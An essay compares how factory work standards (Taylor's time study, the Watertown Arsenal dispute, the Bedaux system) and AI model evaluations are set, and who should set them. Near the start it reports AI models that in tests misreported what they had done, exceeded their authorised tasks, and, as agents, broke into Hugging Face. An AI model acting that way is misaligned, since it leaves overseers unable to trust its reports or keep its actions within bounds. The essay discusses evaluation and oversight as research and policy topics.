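# Who should set the standards for judging workers and AI systems: the parties themselves or outside experts

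## What an evaluation standard is and who can set it

An evaluation standard is a rule for judging performance. It specifies what to measure, how and under what conditions to measure it, and what result is good enough. Factories have used such standards since the late nineteenth century to decide how much a worker should produce in an hour, and AI companies now use them to decide whether a model is fit to release. People in both settings disagree about whether the parties bound by the rule or outside experts should write it.

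A machine operator might drill a pin hole in a small metal part hundreds of times a shift. The factory needs a number of pieces that counts as a fair hour's work, because that number decides whether the operator earns a bonus on top of the base wage.

In September 2026, OpenAI used its own tests and its own standard to judge whether a model named GPT-6.1 Astra was ready for release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the company dropped a planned October release after the tests. In some of them the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had authority to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became available on 17 November, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и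 Sol* (2026).

### The decisions inside a standard

Somebody has to settle at least eight separate matters before a pass mark means anything.

| Decision | Drilling job | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Good pieces per hour | Staying within the authorised task |
| Method | Timing each part of the job | Setting hard tasks and scoring the model's actions |
| Test conditions | Tools, lighting, supply of parts | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, safeguards on or off |
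| Pass mark | Minutes allowed per piece | Highest acceptable rate of violations |
| Who runs the test | Company engineer, union engineer or consultant | Developer, hired tester or government institute |
| Who pays | Usually the employer | Developer, customer or taxpayer |
| Who may publish | Management, the union or both | Developer, tester or both |
| Who hears a dispute | Foreman, grievance committee or arbitrator | Company management, regulator or court |

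Seemingly technical choices of method and conditions can settle the result before anyone discusses the pass mark. Pigage and Tucker (1954), in *Motion and Time Study*, a University of Illinois guide for managements and unions, described time study as an attempt to find out how much work a trained operator can do in a given time. The operator must follow a "certain" method, under "certain" conditions and at a "certain" pace, with "certain" allowances for delay. Each plant has to decide what "certain" means, and management may do that alone or together with the employees or their union.

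People who test AI models have to make the same decisions. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, advised outside testers to settle their purpose and define precisely what they are measuring before running any tests. It also said that scoring rules should be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. To find out the most a model can do, a tester has to search for the prompt that suits it.

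Writing a test and running it are also different jobs, although *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the boundary between them can blur. On the further question of payment, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* (Tech Policy Press) proposes building trusted third-party institutions before a first disaster forces action. They would be modeled on TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began by inspecting steam boilers.

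According to a summary by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, a Canadian government institute argues that testers should be open about a test's purpose and method but practise "selective disclosure". This means withholding details that could help someone misuse a model or that could leak the test into a model's training data.

Martin's (1961) Boston University business thesis, *Standard data from work-factor predetermined times*, described factories where the foreman had to check the engineer's judgement of a worker's pace. The foreman and the engineer both belonged to management, and if they could not agree at once, they appealed to a higher authority.

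### Four ways to set one

A standard can come from one party alone, usually the employer or the developer. In its launch announcement for an earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI published the results of a test it had written and run itself after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI gave a model a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether it went beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

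A negotiated standard is one agreed between parties with different interests. The agreement can cover a little or a lot. Pigage and Tucker knew of employee groups that waited until management had set the rates, then objected through the plant's formal grievance procedure. Others had won the right to review rates before they took effect. Some went further and supplied their own trained people to make the studies alongside company engineers.

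Outside experts can also set the standard, such as consultants who time workers with stopwatches or researchers who publish a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). A public authority can do so too, through a law or an official code. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that a model evaluation is valid and that others can reproduce it.

In practice, most standards combine decisions by more than one party. For example, a law may require a test, while the company chooses the tester and a consultant supplies the method.

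### Outside is not the same as independent

An outside expert is a specialist from outside the organisation being measured, no matter who hires or pays them. Independence is a stronger condition, which requires that the parties' interests not influence pay, choice of staff, access or publication.

The early efficiency consultants met only the weaker condition. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who brought the stopwatch into factory management, insisted that a firm needed an outside expert to introduce his methods properly. Managers hired these experts for short engagements, and Nelson (1995), in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940*, found that the consultants "concentrated on goals that would justify their employment". Charles Bedaux, among the most successful of them, promised to save a client more money than he charged. The professional societies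 briefly tried to regulate entry and certify competence, then gave up. Many workers suspected that time study would lead to rate cutting, meaning lower pay per piece once they produced more. Nelson judged that in many cases they were right, and he counted the strike at Watertown Arsenal, a US Army works, among the results.

Suppose the drilling firm brings in such a consultant. He has no history with the foreman and no stake in the drill press. But the manager pays him, picks the operator he will time and reads his report first, and he would like another contract. These ties give the operator a reason to doubt the consultant's figure even if the consultant is skilled, though it may still be correct.

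AI testing has similar arrangements. An OpenAI speaker in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* explained that the company recruits outsiders to its own Red Teaming Network, whose members try to provoke failures and discover new risks. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, works inside an AI company with some access to its systems and staff, but could be largely independent if another body paid the salary and controlled the report. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), concludes that independent evaluations presented as audits will need criteria for the auditor as well as for the audit.

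### How a time study produces a number

In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) contrasted his "task management" with the best ordinary management, under which workers gave their initiative in return for some special incentive. To set a task, someone had to know how long the work should take. Time study sets that length by timing the parts of a job.

The engineer first records the method and conditions in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the job. He then splits the job into short elements with clear start and end points. Pigage and Tucker's example, a drilling job, has three elements: swapping the finished part for a new one, clamping it and lowering the drill, and drilling the hole. Machine-controlled time gets its own element because the worker's pace cannot change it. The engineer times each element over many repetitions and takes the average. Martin considered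 60 observations adequate for a job lasting 15 to 30 seconds.

Say that the average for one piece comes to 0.50 minutes, all of it handwork. That is how long this particular worker took. The engineer wants to know how long a normal worker would take, so he makes a judgement, called rating, of how fast the worker was going compared with a normal pace of 100%. If he puts the worker at 110%, then someone at normal pace would need longer:

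Base time = 0.50 × 1.10 = 0.55 minutes

Nobody can drill all day without a pause, so he adds an allowance for rest, here 15%:

Standard time = 0.55 × 1.15 = 0.6325 minutes

Sixty minutes divided by 0.6325 gives about 95 pieces an hour, and that becomes the pass mark.

If another observer takes the same stopwatch reading but rates the same worker at 90%, the base time falls to 0.45 minutes, the standard time falls to 0.5175 minutes, and the pass mark rises to about 116 pieces an hour. The 110% rating allows 22% more time per piece than the 90% rating. An operator who makes 100 pieces an hour beats the standard based on the 110% rating by about 5% and falls about 14% short of the one based on the 90% rating.

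Two honest observers can rate the same worker differently. In levelling, as Martin described it, the observer grades skill, effort, conditions and consistency, then adds up the fixed values for those grades. Excellent skill (+0.08), good effort (+0.05), fair conditions (−0.03) and average consistency (0) add up to +0.10, which is a rating of 110%. An observer who thinks the same worker's skill is only fair (−0.10) and everything else is average gives a rating of 90%.

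Engineers knew about the problem, but by Martin's account they generally regarded an error of 5% either way as minor. Within that tolerance, two observers of a worker at exactly normal pace could set standards of 99 and 110 pieces an hour. Martin knew of no way to remove subjective judgement from rating, and he warned against the engineer who starts from the standard he wants and works backward to the rating. With the figures above, a manager who has already decided on 116 pieces an hour can get that standard by rating the worker at 90%, without changing the recorded times.

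Other parts of a time study besides rating also depend on judgment. R. F. Hoxie, an investigator for the US Commission on Industrial Relations, listed 17 factors in time study that could vary with human will. The rest allowance is one of them. Reducing it from 15% to 10% raises the first observer's standard from 95 pieces an hour to 99. Pigage and Tucker thought that management and labour could settle rest allowances by study and agreement.

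### Five arguments about who should decide

Disputes over who should set a standard mostly involve five arguments. One is that people who do a job or build a system know details that outsiders will miss. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an AI industry body, said that internal teams have "deep knowledge of their systems", while acknowledging that outsiders have "methodological independence".

The usual objection to letting the parties set the standards is conflict of interest. A developer gains from a lenient test of its own system, and an employer gains from a strict test of its workers. NTIA warned that organisations may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves.

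The argument from consent is that people resist a standard they had no part in making, even if it is accurate. Pigage and Tucker considered the employees' acceptance of the final figure one criterion for a successful time study.

A standard should also resist gaming, meaning attempts to improve the result without improving the performance. A worker can slow down while the engineer is watching. A developer can train a model on the test questions, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggested keeping questions or answers private.

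Finally, comparability requires that a score mean the same thing in every factory and for every model. Even if two parties agree on a standard that suits them both, a customer, a regulator or workers at another plant may still be unable to compare the result with anyone else's.

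## The stopwatch dispute at Watertown Arsenal, 1911 to 1915

Taylor wanted engineers to set production standards because managers did not know how long jobs should take, and workers had good reason not to tell them. He argued this in 1903 and again in 1911, when moulders at Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts walked out over the use of a stopwatch to time their work. Congress then held hearings, and the economist Robert Hoxie later led a federal investigation.

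### Taylor's case for the expert

Taylor wrote that employers got their idea of a proper day's work from their own experience, which had often "grown hazy with age", or from occasionally watching their men. The better ones recorded the shortest time anyone had taken on each job. Employers could not learn from any of this how fast a man could work if he tried.

The workers knew more about the work than their employers did, but they hid it. Americans called working slowly on purpose "soldiering", and Taylor thought it was almost universal. He put some of it down to a natural wish to take things easy. The more serious kind, which he called systematic soldiering, was a joint effort to keep the employer from learning how fast the work could go.

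Taylor blamed this on the way employers set pay. An employer usually had in mind a maximum that each class of worker should earn in a day. Suppose a moulder makes 20 castings a day at 10 cents each and earns $2.00. He then speeds up to 30 castings and earns $3.00. If his employer thinks $2.25 is enough for a moulder, the employer can cut the price to 7.5 cents a casting. The moulder now makes 50% more castings than he did at first for 12.5% more pay, and if he goes back to 20 a day, he earns only $1.50.

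Taylor wrote that after two or three such cuts, a man resolves to have no more if soldiering can prevent it. Older workers taught this to younger ones. They also pressured anyone who looked likely to set a record, because a record raised one man's wages for a while and left everyone after him working harder for the same money.

Drury's *Scientific Management* (1915) describes an earlier dispute between Taylor and workers at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia, where he became machine-shop foreman in 1882. The men were on piece work and, in Taylor's view, turned out about a third of a good day's work. They feared that management would cut the rate if it learned how much they could produce. Taylor decided that the trouble arose mainly because management did not know what a day's work was.

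Taylor's remedy was the time study. Management would plan each man's task at least a day ahead, and a man who finished it in the time allowed would earn 30% to 100% above his ordinary wages. "What constitutes a fair day's work will be a question for scientific investigation," Taylor wrote, and no longer something to haggle over. He expected soldiering to stop because workers would have no reason for it.

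This argument is serious because a foreman's guess is also a judgement, and he leaves no record of how he reached it, whereas another engineer can check the method and readings of a time study. Taylor also saw that bargaining between employers and workers can neglect a third party, a weakness its supporters tend to overlook. This third party is "the whole people", who buy the product and so pay both the wages and the profits, and Taylor ranked their rights above those of the other two. An employer and a union could agree on a slow standard and pass the cost on to customers or, in an army arsenal, to taxpayers.

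His most famous example, however, went beyond what measurement could establish. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, a gang of about 75 men loaded pig iron at an average of 12½ long tons per man per day. Taylor's team concluded that a first-class man should load 47 or 48. They picked a labourer, whom Taylor called Schmidt, and offered to raise his pay from $1.15 to $1.85 a day if he loaded 47 tons. His pay rose by about 60%, while the wage cost of loading a ton fell from about 9.2 cents to 3.9 cents.

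Taylor expected readers to find this unjust. He replied that management had supplied the method and that most of the saving would reach the public as cheaper iron. He also claimed that careful and impartial experiments had determined what pay rise was in the man's own best interest. Timing could show that a strong man could load 47 tons, but whether $1.85 was fair pay for it was a different kind of question. Taylor presented both answers as findings. Nelson considered the story itself largely apocryphal.

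### The walkout and the hearings

The name "scientific management" was less than a year old when the moulders walked out. In October 1910 the lawyer Louis Brandeis was preparing to oppose a rise in railway freight rates by arguing that better management would save the railways more than they were asking for. He met a few of the engineers who were to be his witnesses and asked them to agree on one name for their system that would describe it properly and appeal to the imagination. Drury found no periodical articles with "scientific management" in the title before the rate hearings, and 26 in 1911.

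When Carl Barth, one of Taylor's closest associates, began to reorganise Watertown Arsenal, the International Association of Machinists urged its members to complain to their congressmen, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money (2014). In May 1911 Taylor sent Dwight Merrick to the arsenal with a stopwatch. Merrick was neither an army officer nor a skilled moulder who had risen to foreman, so he had no place in the foundry's hierarchy. Taylor had warned the officers to prepare the workers before fully introducing time study, but the officers wanted quick results and went ahead.

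In August a foundry worker refused to let Merrick time him. The arsenal dismissed him for insubordination, and the moulders walked out. They wrote to the commanding officer, Lieutenant Colonel C. B. Wheeler, about the "very unsatisfactory conditions" in the foundry. The army had chosen both the method and Merrick, and Wheeler was in charge of both. In *Scientific Management in Action*, a history of the dispute, Aitken faulted Taylor's supporters for being naive about the emotional side of working life.

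Organised labour then got a wider hearing when a special committee of the House of Representatives, under William B. Wilson, considered whether Congress should forbid the system in government service. The committee sat from 4 October 1911 to 12 February 1912, and its record, *The Taylor and other systems of shop management*, fills three volumes. Taylor testified for more than 12 hours over four days in January. The committee cautiously approved some features of scientific management and condemned others.

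Congress later restricted stopwatches and bonus payments in government shops. In the spring of 1916, the House Committee on Labor also spent four days hearing witnesses on a bill to regulate how supervisors directed government employees' work. It published the proceedings as *Method of directing the work of government employees* (1916).

Few workers could have taken a quarrel this far. Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, called government plants atypical because their workers had unions and political contacts, which made an open dispute more likely if anything went wrong. Moulders in a private foundry could also walk out, but Congress did not oversee their employer.

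### Hoxie's investigation

The US Commission on Industrial Relations, which Congress created in August 1912 to find the causes of industrial unrest, took up the question next. Its nine members included three each for employers, labour and the public. In April 1914 it held four days of hearings on efficiency systems. The engineers generally testified that unions stood in the way of the highest production. Union officials replied that scientific management was unscientific and bad for workers. Other witnesses thought it could be combined with collective bargaining, giving employers and workers an equal voice in setting conditions.

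The commission asked specialists to look further, and Hoxie, who taught at the University of Chicago, led the inquiry. His colleagues were John Frey, who represented organised labour, and Robert Valentine, who was supposed to represent the practitioners of scientific management. According to Basil Manly, who later summarised the study for the commission, nearly all the shops they visited were directed by Taylor, Henry Gantt, Harrington Emerson or other recognised authorities. If so, the faults they found existed even where the system was best applied.

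Hoxie published the results in 1915 as *Scientific Management and Labor*. It listed 17 points at which human will can alter a time study, which counted against the claim that the stopwatch had replaced opinion. Hoxie also examined Taylor's larger claim that scientific management was democratic because managers and workers alike had to obey the facts. Trade unionists instead took democracy in industry to mean that the employer recognised their union and bargained with it.

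Hoxie respected Taylor's idea and thought it might be workable one day. According to 廣瀬's *｢ホクシー報告書｣ と科学的管理*, a Japanese study of the "Hoxie Report", he believed it would first require great advances in psychology and a far more regular and stable industry. The people who announced what science required, and judged fairly between employer and worker, would also have to be very different from the time-study men of the day. Until then, Hoxie proposed a practical test of how much power workers had, compared with employers, to voice their demands and get them met.

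Hoxie found very few practitioners who were democratic in spirit and purpose. Some believed they were democratic but in effect supported a benevolent despotism, and more took the ordinary employer's autocratic attitude.

Hoxie stated his conclusion about bargaining most clearly in an article published in November 1916, after his death. Unions of the time protected their members by holding working conditions steady, while scientific management depended on changing them constantly. For example, a union might agree a rate for a moulding job in spring, and by autumn engineers might have split the job in two, changed the tools and timed it again. The agreed rate would then apply to a job that no longer existed. Hoxie therefore expected that scientific management, even when properly applied, would end effective unionism in its existing form if it became widespread. He thought the growth of scientific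 management was inevitable, so he did not want to suppress it. He wanted society to make up for what workers lost, and he left it to the federal government to decide how.

### Doubts about the investigators

Hoxie's book was not the commission's official report, though many writers have treated it as one. Frank Walsh, the commission's chairman, explained that the commission had run out of time and had formally approved none of its investigators' reports, so they remained personal views. The commissioners could not agree on a final report. Walsh and the three labour members signed the one Manly wrote, and the other five backed a different one.

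Manly drew on Hoxie's study but judged scientific management more harshly. Hoxie had written that it was autocratic in practice, but added, "Whether it is fundamentally and inevitably so will be considered later." Manly repeated the judgment without this reservation. John R. Commons, an economist on the commission, recalled that Walsh had dismissed Hoxie partway through the work, and that Hoxie had hesitated to publish a study he considered unfinished until Commons pressed him. For these reasons, 廣瀬 argues that scholars should stop calling the book the Hoxie Report.

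The choice of Valentine caused more trouble. Hoxie had asked Taylor and the president of the American Federation of Labor to recommend one expert each. The federation proposed Frey. Taylor named several engineers and ruled out Valentine, who he thought lacked the right experience, but Valentine got the place anyway. Gantt wrote to Taylor, surprised that Valentine was neither a manager nor a businessman. Valentine called himself an "industrial counselor" and believed that a management system needed the employees' consent.

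The economist Charles Mixter complained in a 1916 review that both assistants were "out and out labor men". Mixter had an interest of his own. Two years earlier, he had told the commission that he worked as a time-study man. 廣瀬 thinks he went too far about Valentine but agrees that Valentine was not a fit representative of the engineers. The inquiry was supposed to have an expert from each side, but one side had rejected the expert who represented it.

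Other critics objected to how Hoxie did his research. Dexter Kimball, who sympathised with much of the book, thought that Hoxie had analysed people's opinions of the new methods without knowing them at first hand. Mary Gilson remembered that the investigators who came to her factory held a short interview in the office and promised to return but never did. She still thought managers would learn a great deal from reading the book carefully.

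Harlow Person accused Hoxie of "unconscious bias" for comparing scientific management with an industrial democracy that did not yet exist instead of with ordinary management. This is a fair objection to any claim that Taylor's system left workers with less say than before, since a foreman who guessed at a rate did not usually negotiate it either. It does not affect the list of 17 points, because those depend on how an engineer carries out a time study, whatever system it is compared with.

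### Replies from Taylor's defenders

Taylor wrote in 1911 that in thirty years there had not been a single strike among people working in accordance with the principles of scientific management. The claim is almost impossible to test, because a defender can treat any strike as proof that the managers had departed from those principles.

Watertown departed from Taylor's advice to change over one worker at a time and allow two to three years even in a simple plant. The moulders walked out three months after Merrick arrived. But Taylor's own associates installed the system, and Nelson counted Watertown as one of only two government plants that made a thorough attempt at it. There were also strikes at the clothing maker Joseph & Feiss and at American Locomotive, which Nelson blamed on short-term cost cutting.

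Taylor acknowledged that a manager could use accurate time study "as a club" to get a bigger day's work for roughly the same pay. This leaves a gap in his argument. Workers hid their speed because they feared what the employer would do if he found out, and a good time study lets him find out. Better measurement therefore gives workers more cause for fear unless something other than accuracy, such as a binding promise, stops the employer from cutting the rate.

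*The Ideas of Frederick W. Taylor* (Locke, 1982) is the most thorough modern defence of Taylor. Locke, a psychologist who studied work motivation, rejected the charge that Taylor was authoritarian. In Locke's reading, Taylor wanted both managers and workers to defer to knowledge, and he would adopt a worker's method if the worker could prove it was better. Locke also cited the workers who inspected bicycle ball bearings as a case where the expert knew best.

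The workers opposed a shorter day even though Taylor had promised that they would lose no pay. He shortened their day anyway because the evidence showed that it was too long. Locke judged that the results proved Taylor right.

Locke conceded that nobody had fully solved the problem of time study's partly subjective elements, such as the fatigue allowance. He added that workers resist most where they do not trust management, and that managers often cause this distrust by cutting rates. His strongest figures come from field studies he and his students reviewed, in which individual incentive pay raised performance by a median of 30%. This supports Taylor's belief that people work harder for money, but it does not show who should set the targets, since an employer can pay a bonus for reaching a target whether an engineer set it alone or with a union's help.

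Taylor's methods also differed in practice from the system in his books. His immediate associates worked for nearly 200 American businesses between 1901 and 1915, most of them factories. Nelson found that in a third of the factories the consultants caused so much controversy that they never made time and motion studies. At least half of the employees were essentially onlookers. The savings came overwhelmingly from fewer delays, better communication and incentive pay, and hardly at all from new ways of doing the work.

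Defenders can conclude from this that Watertown was unusual and that the consultants did much useful work without a stopwatch. But it also weakens Taylor's evidence, because if many of his satisfied clients never timed their workers, their satisfaction cannot show that timing determines what a fair day's work is.

### From judgement to bargaining

Hoxie and Locke disagreed about most of this, but both accepted that time study involves judgement. This does not imply that workers should negotiate the standard, though many supporters of the unions concluded that it did. A doctor uses judgement to read an X-ray, and nobody suggests that the patient and the insurer should bargain over whether the bone is broken. If one engineer's judgement is unreliable, the factory could ask for a second opinion, average several observers' results or bring in an arbitrator.

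The argument for negotiation needs a further premise, and the most convincing one is that some of the judgements are choices about how to treat people, which an observer cannot get right or wrong as he can a measurement. He can time how long a moulder takes to fill a mould, but he cannot measure how tired the moulder should be when he goes home or how the savings should be divided between him and his employer. Taylor set his tasks for a "first-class" man, and timing the work cannot establish that an ordinary man should have to meet the same standard. If both sides have to live with such a choice, both have a claim to take part in it.

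Hoxie relied on a different premise, that nobody then doing time studies was fit to judge impartially between employer and worker. That could change, and if a body that neither side controlled hired and paid the timer, workers would have less reason to bargain over his readings, though they might still want a say in the rest allowance. Valentine's practical premise was that a system fails without the employees' consent. Locke's remark about distrust gives this some support, but a firm guarantee against rate cuts might win their consent without negotiation over the times set for each job.

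Taylor was right that bargaining has drawbacks. The ball-bearing inspectors would have voted to keep a working day that was too long, and the public is not represented when an employer and a union settle a rate. The result also depends on how strong each side is. The Watertown moulders had unions and access to Congress. Workers with neither might have had to accept whatever rest allowance the employer offered, even if they had a formal right to negotiate it.

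## The Bedaux consultants and the charge of serving one side

Charles Bedaux was the most successful consultant of the generation after Taylor. He came to the United States from France in 1906 and worked as a dishwasher and on the Hudson River tunnels before taking a clerical job at a St Louis chemical company. When the company brought in an efficiency expert, Bedaux studied the man's work, told management that the expert had accomplished very little, and took over the job himself. The historian Steven Kreis tells this story in a chapter of Nelson's *A Mental Revolution* (1992).

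Bedaux started his own firm in 1916. By 1931 it had 205 engineers, and 632 plants had adopted his system or were installing it. By one estimate, he had about 500 client firms in the United States, 225 in Britain and 144 in France in 1937. They included General Electric, Eastman Kodak and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). Trade unions in both Britain and the United States accused the firm of using a show of science to get more work out of people for the employer paying its fees.

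### How the engineers entered a plant

Employers liked Bedaux because he promised more output without much new machinery or the years of reorganisation that Taylor had demanded. The British office completed 46% of its 606 installations within twelve months.

Bedaux's engineers began by timing jobs for three or four weeks. Each evening the engineer wrote a report for management to read the next day, with a copy for the firm's technical department in London. The reports estimated how much managers could save. Bedaux's training manual advised engineers to put workers in a frame of mind in which "everyone grows to believe the efficiency man wishes nothing but good to the worker".

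Managers did not always welcome the consultants either. Kreis found that many works managers and foremen saw the system as an attack on their authority, and some tried to wreck it by exposing errors in the engineers' studies. Clients could also lose money. A Glasgow biscuit maker, Cooper's & Co., paid more than £3,000 in fees and spent £12,000 on machinery the engineer recommended, and its wage bill rose by £5,000 a year. At the end of the ten-month installation, it was losing about £2,000 a year.

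### One minute of work and rest

Bedaux measured every job in a unit he called the B, which was one minute divided between work and rest in proportions that depended on the strain. A light job might count as 52 seconds of work and 8 of rest, and a heavy one as 35 and 25. Bedaux claimed this let him compare any two kinds of labour on one scale.

The B is close to the standard minute of an ordinary time study. The drilling job described earlier had a standard time of 0.6325 minutes per piece, including a 15% rest allowance, so each piece would be worth 0.6325 B. An average worker under average conditions was supposed to reach 60 B an hour, which Bedaux called normal performance. His engineers thought 80 B an hour was entirely possible in a well-run plant.

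A worker's bonus depends heavily on the rest fraction. Suppose an operator drills 120 pieces an hour. With a 15% rest allowance he earns 75.9 B, 15.9 above normal. With 10% he earns 72.6 B for the same pieces, and his bonus shrinks by about a fifth. Operators could not tell which allowance was right, because the firm did not disclose how its engineers calculated it.

### Who got the bonus

Workers received their hourly base rate whatever they produced, plus a bonus for each B above 60 an hour. Each extra B was worth one-sixtieth of the hourly rate. Bedaux recommended giving 75% of that amount to the worker and 25% to supervisors and others whose work helped production.

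A worker who keeps up 80 B an hour for eight hours makes 640 B, against 480 at normal performance:

Bonus = (640 − 480) ÷ 60 × 0.75 = 2 hours' pay

Total = 8 + 2 = 10 hours' pay

Output is a third above normal and pay is a quarter above the base rate. The supervisors and helpers share another 40 minutes' pay. The employer therefore pays 10 hours and 40 minutes' wages for 640 units, or one minute's pay per unit, the same as at 60 units an hour.

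So the employer saved on wages by getting people up to 60 B an hour. One weekly record from British-American Tobacco in 1929 covers twelve operations, including packing, soldering and nailing cases. They averaged 23.2 B an hour before the system came in and 39.8 afterwards, a rise of 72%. No operation averaged 60 over the week, so most of the extra work earned no bonus, though some individuals may have passed 60.

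This explains a complaint in *"Bedaux" and the Workers* (Kilner, 1937), a hostile socialist article, that output per worker often rose by 50% to 75% while earnings rose by 10% to 20%. The article took the complaint from the firm's own claims and the *New Statesman*. The figures fit the pay rule if workers started at about 45 B an hour. Going from 45 to 68 raises output by 51% and pay by 10%, and going from 45 to 76 raises output by 69% and pay by 20%.

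The American company later dropped the 75% rule, and Time's *Bedaux Reformed* (1942) reported that the whole bonus now went to the worker. The change came under Albert Ramond, who took over after unions wrecked a publicity tour that Bedaux had planned for late 1937, so it happened between late 1937 and January 1942. Under the new rule, the worker at 80 B an hour would earn 10 hours and 40 minutes' pay, a third above base. The employer's bonus bill would stay the same, but supervisors would no longer profit from pushing workers to go faster.

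### The strike at Wolsey and other disputes

Wolsey, a large hosiery firm, brought the Bedaux company into its Leicester factory in 1931. Newitt's *The Bedaux Strike at Wolsey*, a local history, draws on his 1983 interview with Millicent Hillebrand, who worked there. She remembered "public school boys" timing girls of about sixteen, who were quicker than she was at 23. Her basic pay was 32s 6d for a week of about 50 hours. The firm paid any bonus in a separate envelope, and one week hers contained a halfpenny.

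The hosiery union tried to remove the system's hardships rather than reject it outright, and Wolsey promised not to extend the system to other plants until there was "reasonable satisfaction" with it. The union's secretary, Horace Moulden, could not get the problems fixed. He blamed this partly on the rigidity of the system as Bedaux officials explained it to him, not on Wolsey alone.

In December 1931 Wolsey broke its promise and introduced the system at Coalville without telling the union. The women there refused to work under it, and the company locked them out. Workers at the other factories then struck, and the union supported almost the entire workforce of 2,000 women and 1,000 men. The directors said the union was interfering with their right to run the business. They gave way on 10 February 1932 and agreed to alter the system.

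Hillebrand recalled that the firm then retimed the disputed jobs, this time using an average worker. "We got a good deal," she said. The strikers had changed whom the firm timed, but Wolsey kept the Bedaux system. The strike cost the union £25,000, or about £8 for each worker, which was roughly five weeks of Hillebrand's basic pay. Newitt does not regard the strike as a conclusive victory, because unemployment and falling membership left the union too weak to press for more.

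Kreis counted 36 stoppages against Bedaux in Britain between 1929 and 1939. Those at Boulton & Paul in 1931 and Richard Johnson & Nephew in 1934 each lasted more than four months. He thought time studies set off most of the strikes, with Communist agitation adding to the hostility. He also cites Jeremy Egolf's history of a struggle against the system at the Willapa Harbor lumber mills in the United States in 1933–35. By the late 1930s the Bedaux name was such a liability in Britain that the firm told an engineer being sent to the manufacturer Joseph Lucas never to mention it there. The firm also renamed the B the "Allowed Minute" or the "Point".

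### What the unions concluded

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's national union federation, published its inquiry as a 15-page pamphlet, *Bedaux* (about 1933). It consulted experts in industrial psychology, who considered the engineers' task impossible because a job takes both mental and physical effort under changing conditions, and nobody had a scientific way to express all of that in one unit. The TUC dismissed Bedaux's claim as "unsound".

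The TUC had members to defend, and industrial psychologists were themselves selling advice to factories, so neither was a neutral judge. But their argument does not depend on their motives, and Bedaux could have answered it by publishing his method. The same argument applies to a rest allowance that a union engineer works out. They objected to Bedaux's claim of scientific proof, and their objection would not apply to an engineer who presented the same allowance as a proposal.

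The General Federation of Trade Unions had already produced its own *Report on the Bedaux and kindred systems* (1932). Both it and the TUC urged members to fight the system, according to Kreis, and the TUC advised them to get it modified where they could not defeat it. The TUC found many cases in which unions had won concessions, but said that accepting the system did not mean enthusiasm or even approval. *Scientific management at work* (Weatherburn, 2014) describes the leaders of the TUC and the Transport and General Workers' Union as adapting to the system in the early 1930s, while the engineering union and the Communist Party opposed it more loudly.

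The British government left the question to the parties. When asked in November 1937, the Minister of Labour said that his department had not investigated Bedaux, although it had intervened in a number of disputes over the system (Hansard, 1937). The department had made no inquiry like Hoxie's.

The Baltimore branch of the American Federation of Labor condemned Bedaux that same month, when he was about to manage a tour of the United States by the Duke and Duchess of Windsor. Other union bodies passed similar resolutions. Because of the protests, the tour was cancelled and Bedaux soon lost control of his American company.

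### Gains, and plants that kept the system

The firm's defenders could point to many satisfied clients, and some workers earned more. The firm told employers to expect wages to rise by 15% or 20% while unit costs fell by 20%. Time repeated the firm's claim to have raised efficiency by 80% in the repair department of a US Steel plant at Gary, where the number of repair workers also rose by 10%. These figures came from a firm selling its own services, and the losses at the Glasgow biscuit firm show that clients did not always get the promised savings.

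A US Bureau of Labor Statistics study, *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (Joiner and Kennedy, 1942), provides better evidence on what made such systems tolerable. It drew on visits to 66 plants with various kinds of incentive pay, including Bedaux's. Workers distrusted formulas based on units such as the "B-hour" because a change in the unit could hide a cut in the rate. Managers in several plants said that output rose by 20% to 30% as soon as they guaranteed piece rates for the length of a job. An increase of that size fits Taylor's account of soldiering.

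In some plants the union could send an observer when an engineer retimed a disputed job, challenge the rest allowance and the rating, and take the case to senior management. Joiner and Kennedy found that bitter opposition sometimes gave way to at least passive acceptance once workers could readily appeal. They interviewed people about their attitudes and did not compare the plans' results, so their study does not show whether the contested standards were more accurate.

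Ramond took the American Bedaux company in the same direction. He now recommended calling in foremen and union leaders at the start of a job, and his engineers rarely worked in plants without a union. In 1941 they worked in 83 plants, most of them in industries with strong unions.

### Who hired them, and whether they were outsiders

The complaint that the client paid Bedaux's engineers is about who hired them, and it also applies to an engineer on the company's own staff, who depends on the employer for his wages. If a union had hired Bedaux's firm, the engineers could have been biased towards the workers instead. Having someone else pay the consultant might remove the bias towards the employer, an idea economists later tested with auditors in Gujarat, but the consultant would still want to be hired again.

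Secrecy has more to do with being an outside seller. Unlike a factory's own engineer, Bedaux had a commercial reason to hide the rest formula, because he made his living by licensing a method that rivals could copy. A client could still have refused to buy a standard that its workers couldn't check. Bedaux's engineers also timed people in secret, hiding behind pillars with their stopwatches, according to Time. Some employers' own staff did the same.

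The charge that fits outsiders best is that they don't know the trade. An outsider who stays a few weeks will miss things a machine operator knows, and Joiner and Kennedy noted that an outside firm also lacks the friendships and local ties that can restrain a plant's own managers. Once the engineer leaves, those managers may have to run a system they barely understand. But many companies' own time-study men had never done the jobs they timed, and some plants solved the problem by accepting only people with years of production experience.

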